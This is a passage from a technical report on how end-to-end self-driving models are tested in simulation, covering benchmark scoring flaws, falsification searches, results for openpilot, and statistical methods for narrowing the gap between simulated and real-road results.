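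Unlike most modular systems, end-to-end models don't state their acceleration and braking limits explicitly, so Li and colleagues measured them. In one test, they placed an obstacle ahead of a moving car and increased the distance until the car stopped in time. InterFuser needed 2.3 metres to stop from 5 m/s and 1.8 seconds to cover five metres from a standstill. With a five-metre merge zone and a car approaching at 5 m/s, the smallest safe gap is 5 m/s × 1.8 s + 2.3 m = 11.3 m, which matches the critical gap in their results.

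They then tested a grid of gaps around the critical value and looked more closely at the intervals in which the car switched from waiting to pulling out. The last step resembles the boundary search in the pedestrian example, but no optimiser steered the tests towards a crash.

A copy of the model under test also drives the approaching car, so any collision counts against the model, even if the approaching car rear-ends the merging one. CARLA can produce different sensor data from the same starting state, so Li and colleagues ran each test five times. In one test, InterFuser started from a standstill with an 11.3-metre gap and the stationary car 400 metres along the road. The five runs produced two safe merges, one safe wait and two collisions.

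The models' results depended heavily on the manoeuvre:

- Merging went best. All four models sometimes waited safely and sometimes merged safely, and problems were most common near the critical gap.
- In the lane-change test, InterFuser crashed at gaps of up to 25 metres. MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive never changed lanes, even when they had plenty of room. In a follow-up test, LMDrive did not change lanes on an empty road either.
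- At yield signs, none of the models reliably gave way. LMDrive often turned right instead of going straight on, and sometimes ended up on the pavement.
- At lights that had just turned yellow, InterFuser and MILE usually got across in time. But when Li and colleagues showed them a red light, they drove through that too. TransFuser always stopped. At its top speed of 4 m/s, it could not have covered the approach and the 20-metre junction in the five seconds before the side road's light turned green.

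A crash count alone would be misleading, because a car can ignore traffic lights or never change lanes and still get through a test without a collision.

Li and colleagues had already run the same tests on four modular systems: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They judged the overall failure rates comparable, but the end-to-end models had more trouble with simple driving. Three of the four modular systems could wait safely at a yield sign, and only Autoware was too cautious to change lanes. Only the end-to-end models had problems with leaving the road or taking the wrong route. Their top speeds ranged from 14 to 23 km/h, and Li and colleagues warn that some design flaws may appear only at higher speeds.

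### Problems with the CARLA Leaderboard score

Published results on the CARLA Leaderboard, which uses longer routes with ordinary traffic and staged hazards, were available for all four end-to-end models. The score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each incident. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28.

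Li and colleagues ran the models on four sets of Leaderboard routes and checked the accidents by hand. Background vehicles had caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, but those accidents still lowered the models' scores. Five of the ten types of staged hazard involve rule-breaking road users, damaged roads or conflicting traffic lights, so some of the crashes may have been unavoidable. TransFuser came second overall even though it caused more accidents in ordinary traffic than any other model.

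A model that stops early also has fewer chances to incur penalties. On one set of ten routes, LMDrive left the route on six and got stuck on three. Its average penalty factor was 0.94, the best of the four models, probably because it drove so little. Its score was still only 27.1 because of its low completion rate.

The Leaderboard recorded no merging crashes for InterFuser, TransFuser or LMDrive, whereas CCTest found some for all four models. But the longer routes revealed problems that CCTest is not designed to find. MILE ran 1.71 red lights per kilometre on one set of routes, and LMDrive ran 2.89 on another. CCTest's standard traffic-light test starts as the light turns yellow, so it could not show that a model ignores a light that has been red for some time. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the faults the other can detect.

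### Hand-written hazards in Safe2Drive

Newer models do much better on standard CARLA routes. On Bench2Drive, whose driving score also combines route completion with incident penalties, LEAD scored 94.70 and SimLingo 85.07. LEAD uses cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), while SimLingo uses only cameras. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these two models could also handle common hazards, using 100 hand-designed scenarios with work zones, jaywalking pedestrians, and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings.

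LEAD's average score fell to 39.95 and SimLingo's to 41.00.

| Scenario type | Scenarios | LEAD: driving score | LEAD: runs with a collision | SimLingo: driving score | SimLingo: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 39.95 | 43% | 41.00 | 45% |

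The totals are close, but LEAD had the higher score in work zones and SimLingo in the pedestrian scenarios. With only ten jaywalking scenarios, each one changes the collision rate by ten percentage points. The models' high scores on Bench2Drive do not carry over to these hazards. Sahu and colleagues chose scenarios that they expected to be challenging, so the results do not measure how often either model would fail in ordinary traffic.

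They also calculated a stricter score, which adds three kinds of penalty:

- The score falls by a factor of 0.8 for each collision before which the car did not slow down.
- Hitting a cone, barrel or other work-zone object costs a factor of 0.5.
- Each stretch of road on which the car strays too far from its lane position costs a factor of 0.95 or 0.9, depending on how far it strays.

These penalties reduced LEAD's average only from 39.95 to 36.88, and SimLingo's from 41.00 to 37.58. Sahu and colleagues then multiplied each average by the share of short driving segments in which acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) all stayed within set limits. That share was 0.321 for LEAD and 0.406 for SimLingo, giving final scores of 11.85 and 15.27. Most of the extra drop thus comes from rough driving, not the additional safety penalties. Rough driving can result from poor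 control, but a hard stop to avoid hitting a child may also exceed the limits. Sahu and colleagues give no equivalent score for Bench2Drive, so it is unclear how much rougher the driving became in their scenarios.

In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child came into the camera's view. If it was travelling at about that speed when the child appeared, it had roughly 6.5 metres left. A system that reacted in 0.2 seconds and braked at 8 m/s² would need just over 8 metres to stop, so it would also have reached the child's position, though at about half the speed. SimLingo may therefore have been going too fast before the child appeared. LEAD had 1.2 seconds, enough for such a system to stop from nearly 29 km/h, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h. Safe2Drive does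 not have CCTest's check that a safe response exists, so a tester would need to make this kind of calculation before treating a collision as a fault.

SimLingo hit fixed objects in 16 of 33 storm scenarios, compared with 6 of 34 on clear days. LEAD, which has radar and lidar, hit them in 7 of 33 storm scenarios and 9 of 34 on clear days. Sahu and colleagues take this as evidence that radar and lidar may be necessary in poor visibility. That is plausible, but LEAD and SimLingo also differ in their networks and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the sensors. Training the same model with and without radar and lidar would be a better test.

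### Tests with realistic camera images

Other simulators use neural reconstruction, which learns a 3D scene from a recorded drive and renders new camera views of it. NeuroNCAP, released in 2024, was an early example. It used hand-designed collision courses and varied their details at random, so it did not use guided search either.

Its successor in spirit, *Gen-NCAP* by Li, Wang and colleagues, creates scenarios from text prompts. A user might ask for a white car crossing ahead from the right. Image and 3D generators create the car, and the general-purpose AI model GPT-4o chooses its size and path. The simulator inserts the car into a recorded scene, and a video model cleans up each image before the driving model receives it. The researchers produced 300 scenarios from 47 recorded scenes, covering eight types inspired by Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. The prompts do not depend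 on how the driving model performed in earlier runs, so this is scenario generation rather than falsification.

The experiments covered UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, all research models with published weights. Mercedes-Benz employees helped write the paper, but it contains no results for Mercedes' own driving system. DiffusionDrive had the lowest collision rate, but VAD had the highest score on a measure that also takes severity into account. That score is 100 for a run without a collision and 100/(1 + ksv) otherwise, where s is the volume of the object hit, v is the car's speed at impact, and k is a weight for the type of object.

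The choice of k matters because the measure uses volume. A box around a car holds about 12 cubic metres and one around an adult pedestrian about 0.6, so k has to be 20 times larger for the pedestrian just for the two collisions to count as equally serious.

UniAD came first on a separate measure of responsiveness, log(1 + a²) × (1 + L), where a is acceleration and L is the distance from the recorded path. This measure rewards strong reactions whether or not they are right. Braking at 6 m/s² scores the same as speeding up at 6 m/s², and swerving into another lane can raise the score. The collision measures are therefore a better guide to which model handled the scenarios safely.

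*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for testing end-to-end systems, describes two platforms from 2025 that also generate dangerous traffic. The first, "Driving in Corner Case", runs the driving model in ordinary traffic. It then chooses new paths for other vehicles that are likely to cause a collision but still look realistic, renders the images, and runs the model again. This is a short guided search, because what happened in the first run affects the second.

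SafeMVDrive generates videos from several camera positions. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, selects the most dangerous vehicle. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, plans that vehicle's path, and SafeMVDrive turns the result into video. As Song and colleagues describe it, the driving model's performance does not influence the next video. Running a driving model on the finished video would be an open-loop test.

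### Guided searches for dangerous situations

Several other methods in Song and colleagues' review use the results of one run to choose the next. AutoFuzz (2023) combines an evolutionary search with a neural network that predicts which scenarios are likely to reveal new traffic violations. It uses the simulator's rules for describing scenes, so it doesn't waste runs on scenarios the simulator cannot create. EpiTESTER (2024) temporarily fixes the parameters that seem least important, which helps when a scenario has too many parameters to search at once.

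MORLOT (2023) changes the car's surroundings as it drives. It tracks several requirements and uses reinforcement learning to push the car towards violating whichever one it is closest to breaking. "Suicidal Pedestrian" (2023) trains a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions. Like adaptive stress testing, it needs a reward that excludes unavoidable crashes.

CoCoMagic (2025) compares two versions of a driving system. One search changes the original scenarios and another changes how the method modifies them. Together, the searches look for a modification that makes the two versions differ most in how they break the expected rules. Like Lee's variant of adaptive stress testing, CoCoMagic could help developers find faults that an update introduced.

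Searches can also target the images a model receives. "Driving into Danger" (2023) puts a printed patch on a simulated pedestrian's shirt and adjusts its pattern until an end-to-end model plans an unsafe path. UniAda (2024) changes pixels across many video frames and needs access to the network's internals. A person could wear the patch, but it is much less clear how UniAda's pixel changes would reach a real camera.

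### Openpilot: a shipped system in a simulator

Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, ran an evolutionary search for crashes caused by the way an older version of openpilot combined camera and radar data. They reported more than 150 such errors across two methods of combining the data. To check the cause, they reran failures with a different method to see whether the crash disappeared. This was falsification in the strict sense, but the errors are not evidence of a fault in the driving network, because the data was combined outside it.

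*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for Cinque, a current openpilot model, in 433 scenes reconstructed from recorded drives in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. The surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, so this was a fixed test rather than a search. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route. Otherwise the score depended on how far the car got compared with the recorded human driver, with full marks for 80% of the distance.

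The shipped model averaged 0.377 and scored zero in 247 scenes. In the other 186, its average was about 0.88.

Only 127 of those 247 zeros were dangerous failures, in which the car caused a collision or left the road. A car also scores zero if it safely drives straight on where the route turns left. Openpilot can keep its lane and follow the car ahead, but it takes no route as input and cannot make turns at intersections. Gao and colleagues gave it the simulator's navigation command as a turn signal, but this did not solve the problem.

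The score also depends on software that Gao and colleagues added to turn the model's planned path into a speed and position for the simulated car. The software includes openpilot's own method for slowing down behind another vehicle. Without it, the same model scored 0.245 instead of 0.377. Neither score directly measures openpilot in a customer's car, but the setup with the added software is closer to how the product works.

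A collision score alone is not enough to judge a driving model. Gao and colleagues compared seven models in another simulator, HUGSIM, and Openpilot had the best no-collision score. But it completed only 22% of its routes on average, and it often stopped before reaching the difficult part.

Lao Siji is a version of the openpilot model with route information added and part of the model trained further. Training on recorded human driving reduced the number of zero scores in AlpaSim from 247 to 91. Training on situations the model itself had driven into reduced it to about 35 and raised the average score to 0.907. Much of the original model's poor result therefore came from a mismatch between the model and the task, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the route information from that of the extra training.

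### Do these results apply to FSD or DRIVE AV?

None of these experiments tested FSD or DRIVE AV. The research models learned from different data, and the four in the CCTest study could not reach normal city speeds. A company that has recorded many more work zones may have trained its model to handle situations where LEAD failed, but it may also have missed some, and only testing its software can show which.

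Gao and colleagues' experiments also show that modest changes to a system can greatly change a model's failures. Their final training changed the weights it adjusted by only 3.9% from the shipped version, but together with the new route input, it removed most of the zeros. In a separate experiment, they removed the rule that slows Lao Siji behind other vehicles, along with two minor rules. The number of scenes in which Lao Siji caused a front collision rose from 15 to 76. Testing DRIVE AV's network without its safety stack could likewise give a misleading picture of the full system's failures.

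Li and colleagues found crashes at merges in InterFuser, even though it has a safety layer that adjusts its speed to avoid nearby vehicles and obstacles.

If LEAD steers into a work zone, FSD's developers could recreate the layout and vary the position of the cones. They would need to run this test even if LEAD passes. They could also use CCTest directly, because it needs only the car's measured acceleration and braking.

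### What practitioners report

Practitioners at one car company consider end-to-end testing an urgent problem. Song and colleagues worked with 21 of them, who proposed 12 questions about testing self-driving systems. Five of the practitioners then rated the questions. The two highest-rated, at 4.4 out of 5, were how testing should change for end-to-end systems and how to argue that testing is complete. The question of whether simulation is credible scored 4.2.

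The researchers then selected 17 relevant papers from nearly 1,400 search results. Sixteen were about generating difficult scenarios, and only one was about completeness. The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant and particularly liked CCTest, because differences between systems are easiest to see near the limit of safe driving. They also recognised the problem with pedestrians' clothing, because in their own work they had seen the system partly or completely miss people whose clothes blended into the background.

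The company's engineers were less convinced by methods that search for violations without doing enough to keep the tests realistic. MORLOT's scenarios were hard to interpret, and UniAda's pixel changes might not correspond to anything a camera could record. AutoFuzz seemed promising, but the company did not have the simulation tools to use it at scale. Many of the company's scenarios came from recorded drives, which engineers could not freely change. A company without a suitable simulator may therefore be unable to use guided search, even when its engineers think it is useful.

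*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey of 100 practitioners and researchers, found that respondents at research institutes were more likely than those in industry to use search methods to test individual modules in modular systems. Twenty respondents worked on end-to-end systems, 15 of them at research institutes, and their most common way to create tests was to use real driving data.

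Only about five of Liao and colleagues' respondents worked on end-to-end systems outside research institutes, so the survey cannot show how common guided search is at companies that build these systems. Liao and colleagues also recruited volunteers through personal contacts or unsolicited emails, so the respondents may not be typical. Still, the survey fits what Song and colleagues found at the car company, where engineers have plenty of recorded driving but need additional tools to turn it into scenarios that a search can change.

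Even with those tools, engineers would need to decide when to stop testing. The one paper on completeness in Song and colleagues' review describes a method that groups real drives by the skill they test, such as changing lanes, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible new combinations. The practitioners found this useful but had no agreed way to set a coverage target or decide how much coverage would make a system safe enough.

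## Whether failures in simulation occur on the road

A simulated crash depends on the simulator as well as the driving system. A car may hit a simulated pedestrian because its network failed to recognise her, or because the simulator rendered her in a way no real camera would record. A simulated pass is just as ambiguous. Repeating the scenario with a physical car directly tests whether the result holds on the road. Researchers have rarely done this with end-to-end models, and the best-documented comparisons did not use FSD or name DRIVE AV as the system tested.

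### Where the gap comes from

The simulation-to-road gap has at least five sources: sensor images, vehicle dynamics, timing, other road users and the choice of scenarios. A small error in any one of them can change a test result. In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s. The car reacts after 0.5 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and stops with 2 metres to spare.

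Sensor images matter most for an end-to-end system, because the tester cannot bypass the cameras. The network may steer oddly or brake late if the simulated road surface or a pedestrian's clothes look unlike anything in its training data.

A simulator with inaccurate vehicle dynamics can report a narrow pass where the real car would crash. Suppose the simulator assumes the car brakes at 6 m/s², but the real road is slightly slippery and the car brakes at only 5 m/s². The simulator reports a pass, but the real car needs 20.4 metres to stop and hits the person in its path.

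Timing has a similar effect. Another 0.2 seconds between the camera image and braking adds 2.4 metres to the stopping distance, which is more than the margin. A simulator can pause its clock while the network computes the next path, but a real car keeps moving, and its computer may be slower than the one in the data centre.

Other road users react to the car in real traffic, but many simulators only replay their recorded movements. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the vehicle behind may keep to its recorded speed and hit it. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's research model Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision in 6.9% of simulated drives, most of them rear collisions (5.3% of drives). An attentive driver behind might have avoided some of these.

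The choice of scenarios can mislead a tester even if the simulator reproduces every run perfectly. A search may find a genuine failure that real traffic almost never produces, or miss a common one, as in the earlier low-sun example.

### Spurious failures and missed failures

A comparison between simulation and the road has four possible outcomes.

| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
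| **Fails in simulation** | Confirmed failure: developers can fix it before release | Spurious failure: developers waste time on a fault the car does not have |
| **Passes in simulation** | Missed failure: the fault may reach customers | Confirmed pass |

A spurious failure wastes engineering and track time. Retraining the network to fix it can also do harm, for instance by teaching the car to brake for shadows that appear only in the simulator. But engineers have a good chance of noticing the mistake because they will try to reproduce the crash. They have much less reason to repeat a test that the car passed, so a missed failure can go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

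A tester can reduce missed failures by making the simulated requirement stricter. If the car has to stop at least 3 metres from the pedestrian, the run at 12 m/s fails in simulation, and the tester has a reason to try it on a track. The stricter requirement also produces more spurious failures, in runs that a real car with good brakes would have passed.

### Repeating simulated tests with physical cars

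In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) reran scenarios that a car had failed in simulation, and others it had passed, at GoMentum Station, a test track in California. They had built a digital copy of part of the track from laser scans and photographs. The car was full-size, but its software had separate perception, prediction and planning stages, so it was not an end-to-end system.

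In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates and walks on. A program randomly chose when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. It ran each combination in the LGSVL simulator and gave each run a robustness value. The researchers then repeated representative passes and failures on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

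Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. These percentages could come from as few as 8 unsafe cases (5 of 8) and 15 safe cases (14 of 15). If there were only 8 unsafe cases, the true share of simulated failures that also occur on the track could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

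Even with 93.3% of simulated passes holding up on the track, a tester can miss many failures when passes greatly outnumber failures. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios in simulation and 50 fail. At the rates that Fremont and colleagues measured, about 31 of those 50 would also fail in reality, as would about 63 of the 950 that passed. The number of missed failures could be much lower than 63, because most of the 950 might be easy scenarios, whereas the track cases all came from one awkward crossing. Even so, a tester who repeats only the simulated failures cannot find any that the simulation missed.

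*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) reports a similar comparison with end-to-end networks, but on the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric vehicle with a matching simulator. The three networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, had learned to keep to a lane by copying a human driver. The car drove slowly around a closed track without traffic.

The researchers matched the simulated camera to the real one and calibrated the steering so that both cars had a maximum steering angle of 25 degrees. The networks' steering commands then showed no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real cars, but the cars' paths did. Open-loop replay doesn't reveal such differences either, because the network's commands don't affect the car's path.

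Part of the difference in paths may come from how the car's position was measured. The simulator provided the car's exact distance from the middle of the lane, but the physical car had no sensor for this, so Stocco and colleagues used another network to estimate the distance from the car's camera images. They trained that network on simulated images converted to look real, because only the simulated images came with exact positions.

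They then ran 642 simulations with altered images and compared the failures with those of the physical car. The simulator underestimated the effect of some alterations and overestimated the effect of others, so no single correction factor could fix both errors. Ordinary image corruption caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than in simulation. Adversarial attacks, which change an image specifically to fool the network, worked much better in simulation, and the resulting failures did not correlate with those on the physical car.

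The simulator was still useful for choosing physical tests. Stocco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and seeing how much the steering varied. They report that uncertainty measured in simulation could help testers halve the number of physical tests. The simulated car used 64 repetitions per image, but hardware limited the physical car to 16 if it was to process about 20 images a second.

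### A full-size car on a street in Munich

More recently, in *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tested DAVE-2 in a full-size car, a modified Volkswagen Passat, on a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. DAVE-2 steered using a front camera while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They then rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator from the recorded drive.

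The same network drove the street three times in each of three settings. It completed all three runs on the real street. In CARLA with its normal graphics, it failed all three, leaving the road twice and crashing once, and never got further than 23% of the way. When the researchers replaced CARLA's images with a neural reconstruction of the street, the network completed all three runs.

This is unusually direct evidence that simulated images can cause spurious failures. Only the images differed between the two versions of the simulation; the map, the parked cars and the driving network were the same. A tester using the normal graphics would have wrongly concluded that the network could not drive the street, which it had just driven three times.

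The reconstruction did not reproduce the real driving exactly. The simulated car was outside the reference driving corridor for 67.3% of its path, by an average of about half a metre over those stretches. This did not change the result here, but half a metre could decide whether a car hits a parked van's mirror. The car also steered more smoothly in the reconstruction than on the real street, so a test for jerky steering might have understated the problem.

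Three runs are also very few, since a network that failed 60% of the time would still complete three in a row about 6% of the time. Because the real car never failed, the experiment could not show whether the reconstruction misses failures. To test that, Jannussi and colleagues would need situations in which the real car does fail, which they could create safely with foam obstacles on a closed track. The scene also had no moving traffic, and the network controlled only the steering, so the result covers a small part of what FSD or DRIVE AV does.

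### When the same test gives different results

Some apparent disagreements between simulation and road are due to chance. If a scenario ends in a collision in 20% of runs both in the simulator and on the track, one run on each will give different results 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even though the simulator reproduces the collision rate exactly.

Testers call a simulator flaky if repeating the same test gives different results. Fremont and colleagues found that repeated simulations of one test case differed because the driving software was not deterministic, but these differences were smaller than those between simulation and track tests.

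Automatic searches make flakiness worse because they select the worst results. If 1,000 scenarios each have a 1% chance of a crash, running each once will produce about ten crashes, and each of those ten scenarios will probably pass if repeated. Some failures that occur in simulation but not on the track may therefore be rare events rather than simulator errors. Rerunning a failure several times in the same simulator before testing it on the track would help distinguish the two, and it costs far less than track time.

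A failure that occurs on every run in one simulator may not occur in another. Sorokin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some failures came from the quirks of one simulator. Testers can filter these out by running each scenario in several detailed simulators, but this multiplies the computation, and failures caused by an error that all the simulators share will remain.

### Predicting when two simulators will agree

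Sorokin and colleagues developed SimFusion to save testing time by combining a fast simulator with a slow one. They first run a set of scenarios in both and train a classifier to predict, from the scenario parameters alone, whether the results will match. An evolutionary search then proposes new scenarios. SimFusion runs each one in the fast simulator if the classifier gives a probability of agreement above 0.8, and in the slow simulator otherwise.

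They tested two modular systems. Autoware Mini, which also runs on a research car at the University of Tartu, had to brake for a pedestrian and respond to a car cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner from Munich, had to change lanes on a motorway. The simulators that needed little compute gave both systems the exact positions of other road users and used simplified physics. An end-to-end system could not run in such a simulator because it would have no images to drive from. Its testers would need a way to produce images with less compute.

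The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of Autoware scenarios and 62.3% of FrenetiX scenarios. Nearly all of these matching results were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

The paper states that when the two simulators disagreed, the low-fidelity one had mostly missed failures, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply that it had mostly reported spurious ones. Either way, at most about a quarter of the failures in one simulator were also failures in the other. A fake simulator that passed every scenario would have matched the high-fidelity one more often than the real low-fidelity simulator did, because it would have avoided more spurious failures than the shared failures it missed. An overall agreement rate is therefore a poor measure of a simulator meant to find failures.

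SimFusion still found more failures than either simulator on its own. The table shows the average number of failures per search that also occurred in the more compute-intensive simulator, over six searches with the same time limit.

| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Costly simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini: pedestrian | 16.7 | 76.2 | 246.8 |
| Autoware Mini: cut-in | 0 | 128.7 | 177.3 |
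| FrenetiX: lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 43.8 |

Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the computationally demanding simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator during the search. The failures were also more varied. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures, SimFusion's searches covered 88% to 100% of the groups, compared with 60% to 83% for the demanding simulator alone.

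The cut-in result shows that a low-fidelity simulator can mislead testers. In six searches, it ran 3,675 scenarios without finding one failure that the high-fidelity simulator confirmed. The high-fidelity simulator found 772 failures in 1,920 runs. A tester with only the low-fidelity simulator might have taken its results as a sign of safety.

Much of SimFusion's advantage seems to come from mixing the two simulators rather than from predicting whether they will agree. Sorokin and colleagues also tried choosing the simulator at random, and SimFusion found only 17% more failures than random choice for Autoware and 22% more for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, random choice would therefore find about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the more compute-intensive simulator alone.

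SimFusion also missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the simulator requiring less compute and reran them in the one requiring more. In the rerun, 20% failed in the pedestrian test and 16% in the lane-change test.

A failure counts as "confirmed" here if it recurred in another simulator, which was CARLA for Autoware and BeamNG for FrenetiX. Neither system drove the scenarios on a road or track. In the Munich experiment, CARLA produced the spurious failures. SimFusion's results show how to search a compute-intensive simulator efficiently, but whether the failures found there would also occur on the road depends on how well that simulator matches real driving.

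### Camera images away from the recorded path

Neural reconstruction produced the realistic images in the Munich experiment, but it works well only close to the recorded drive. Gaussian splatting, a common method, represents a street as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until the views from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. Those images contain little information about how the street looks from elsewhere. If the recording car passed only one side of a parked van, the blobs for the other side are largely guesswork. Moving the simulated camera sideways can then produce blur, gaps, ghost images or shapes floating in the air.

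Reconstructed images can be good enough near the recorded path. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three end-to-end research models open-loop on real and reconstructed images from the same drives. The models' errors were very similar on both kinds of image. When the researchers generated new paths for training, however, they discarded any that strayed too far from the recording, because the images became unreliable.

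A falsification search tends to push a car away from the recorded path. A car that heads 10 degrees away from the path is 3.5 metres off it after driving 20 metres. If it then fails to avoid an obstacle, the cause may be poor driving or a smeared image from the simulator.

World models can avoid this limit. OmniDreams, NVIDIA's generative world model, starts with one camera image and a map showing the lanes and a box for each road user. It then generates the next images as the car moves, rather than rebuilding a particular street. It learned what streets usually look like from about 21,000 hours of driving video, so it can fill in views that no camera recorded.

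The same ability allows it to invent content, such as a plausible side street where the real scene has a wall, or to change a car's appearance between images. The images can also contradict the map. When Basant and colleagues edited an unusual object into the first image without adding a box for it, the video often contained visual errors and inconsistent movement. They later trained a version that handles such objects better.

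Contradictions like these could cause both kinds of error. If the model draws a pedestrian who has no box, the car may brake hard for someone the test oracle has no record of. If it fails to draw a pedestrian who has a box, the car may "hit" a person who never appeared in the video. A tester would need to watch the generated video before attributing a failure to the driving system.

Basant and colleagues tested whether the choice of image generator changes the results of a driving test. They ran four driving models in AlpaSim for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes, once with NuRec, which reconstructs recorded scenes, and once with OmniDreams. The traffic, physics and starting conditions stayed the same. Three of the models were versions of Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras. The researchers had built the fourth from OmniDreams.

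The four models ranked in the same order with both image generators. The model built from OmniDreams had the fewest collisions and road departures, and Alpamayo performed worse with fewer cameras. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy" for this kind of evaluation.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance about once in 24 tries, and this ranking was easier to reproduce than most because a model with one camera will usually do worse than the same model with four. Matching rankings also don't show whether the models failed in the same scenes. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two models, but a tester looking for specific failures needs to know whether a crash in a simulated scene would also happen on the road.

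NuRec is also a simulation rather than real driving. Basant and colleagues treat it as a close substitute because they counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, where reconstruction works best. This limit makes the comparison fairer but excludes the larger deviations, where a world model would be most useful.

A separate test of image quality covered larger deviations from the recorded path. NuRec and OmniDreams produced similarly realistic video near the path, but farther away NuRec's score deteriorated sharply while OmniDreams' stayed much more stable. However, the measure compares the overall look of generated and real video, so a convincing street with an invented wall could still score well. OmniDreams also loses quality over time. In 20-second videos, its error on this measure rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, and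 a dangerous situation may well come at the end of a run.

The driving models could also plan a new path only every 533 milliseconds, instead of the usual 100, because OmniDreams produces images in batches. At 14 m/s, the car travels about 7.5 metres between plans. If a pedestrian steps out just after the car has chosen a path, it may therefore cause a crash that the same model would avoid at its normal planning rate. Both generators ran with this delay, so it did not favour either, but it makes the collision rates a poor guide to how the models usually drive.

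### Using simulation to sharpen road measurements

A simulator that is usually wrong in the same way can still be useful, because testers can measure its error on a small number of real drives and correct for it. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, an established statistical method.

The method needs n real drives that testers have also rerun in simulation, as log-to-simulation pipelines like NVIDIA's can do, and k further drives that exist only in simulation. Let F be a result on the road, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and G the result in simulation. The estimate of the average road result is

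average F − β × (average G in the n paired drives − average G in the k extra drives).

Suppose the paired drives happened to take place in unusually heavy traffic. Their simulated distances will then be shorter than those in the extra drives, and the formula raises the road estimate to compensate. The factor β sets the size of the correction. The best value depends on how strongly F and G vary together, and with that value the variance of the estimate is

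Var(F)/n × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between road and simulation results. Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the testers have 100 real drives. With 100 extra simulations, the estimate keeps 68% of its original variance. As the number of extra simulations grows, k/(k + n) approaches 1 and the remaining variance approaches 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or 36%. At that limit, 100 real drives are as informative as about 278 would be without simulation. Reducing the variance further would require more real drives or a simulator whose results correlate more strongly with those on the road.

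Luo and colleagues tested the method on road data from an unnamed driving policy, using an internal NVIDIA simulator based on neural reconstruction. For intersections, they had 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations. The correlation for the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995, and the method reduced the variance by 82.9%. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. The reductions for the other three combinations of road type and measure ranged from 69.5% to 81.7%.

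Such a high correlation is encouraging, but part of it may arise because the simulator rebuilds each scene from the real drive, which puts the other vehicles in nearly the right places. A busy intersection will produce short distances both on the road and in simulation, even if the simulator gets some details of the car's own driving wrong.

Measures closer to danger may correlate less well. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues used open-loop simulation, which takes little compute, to predict closed-loop results. The correlation was only about 0.43 for how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections. At that correlation, even unlimited open-loop tests would leave about 82% of the estimate's variance. They improved the correlation by training a small network to predict the closed-loop result from several measures at once, but paired drives used to train the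 network can't also be used for the estimate.

### When road failures are too rare to pair

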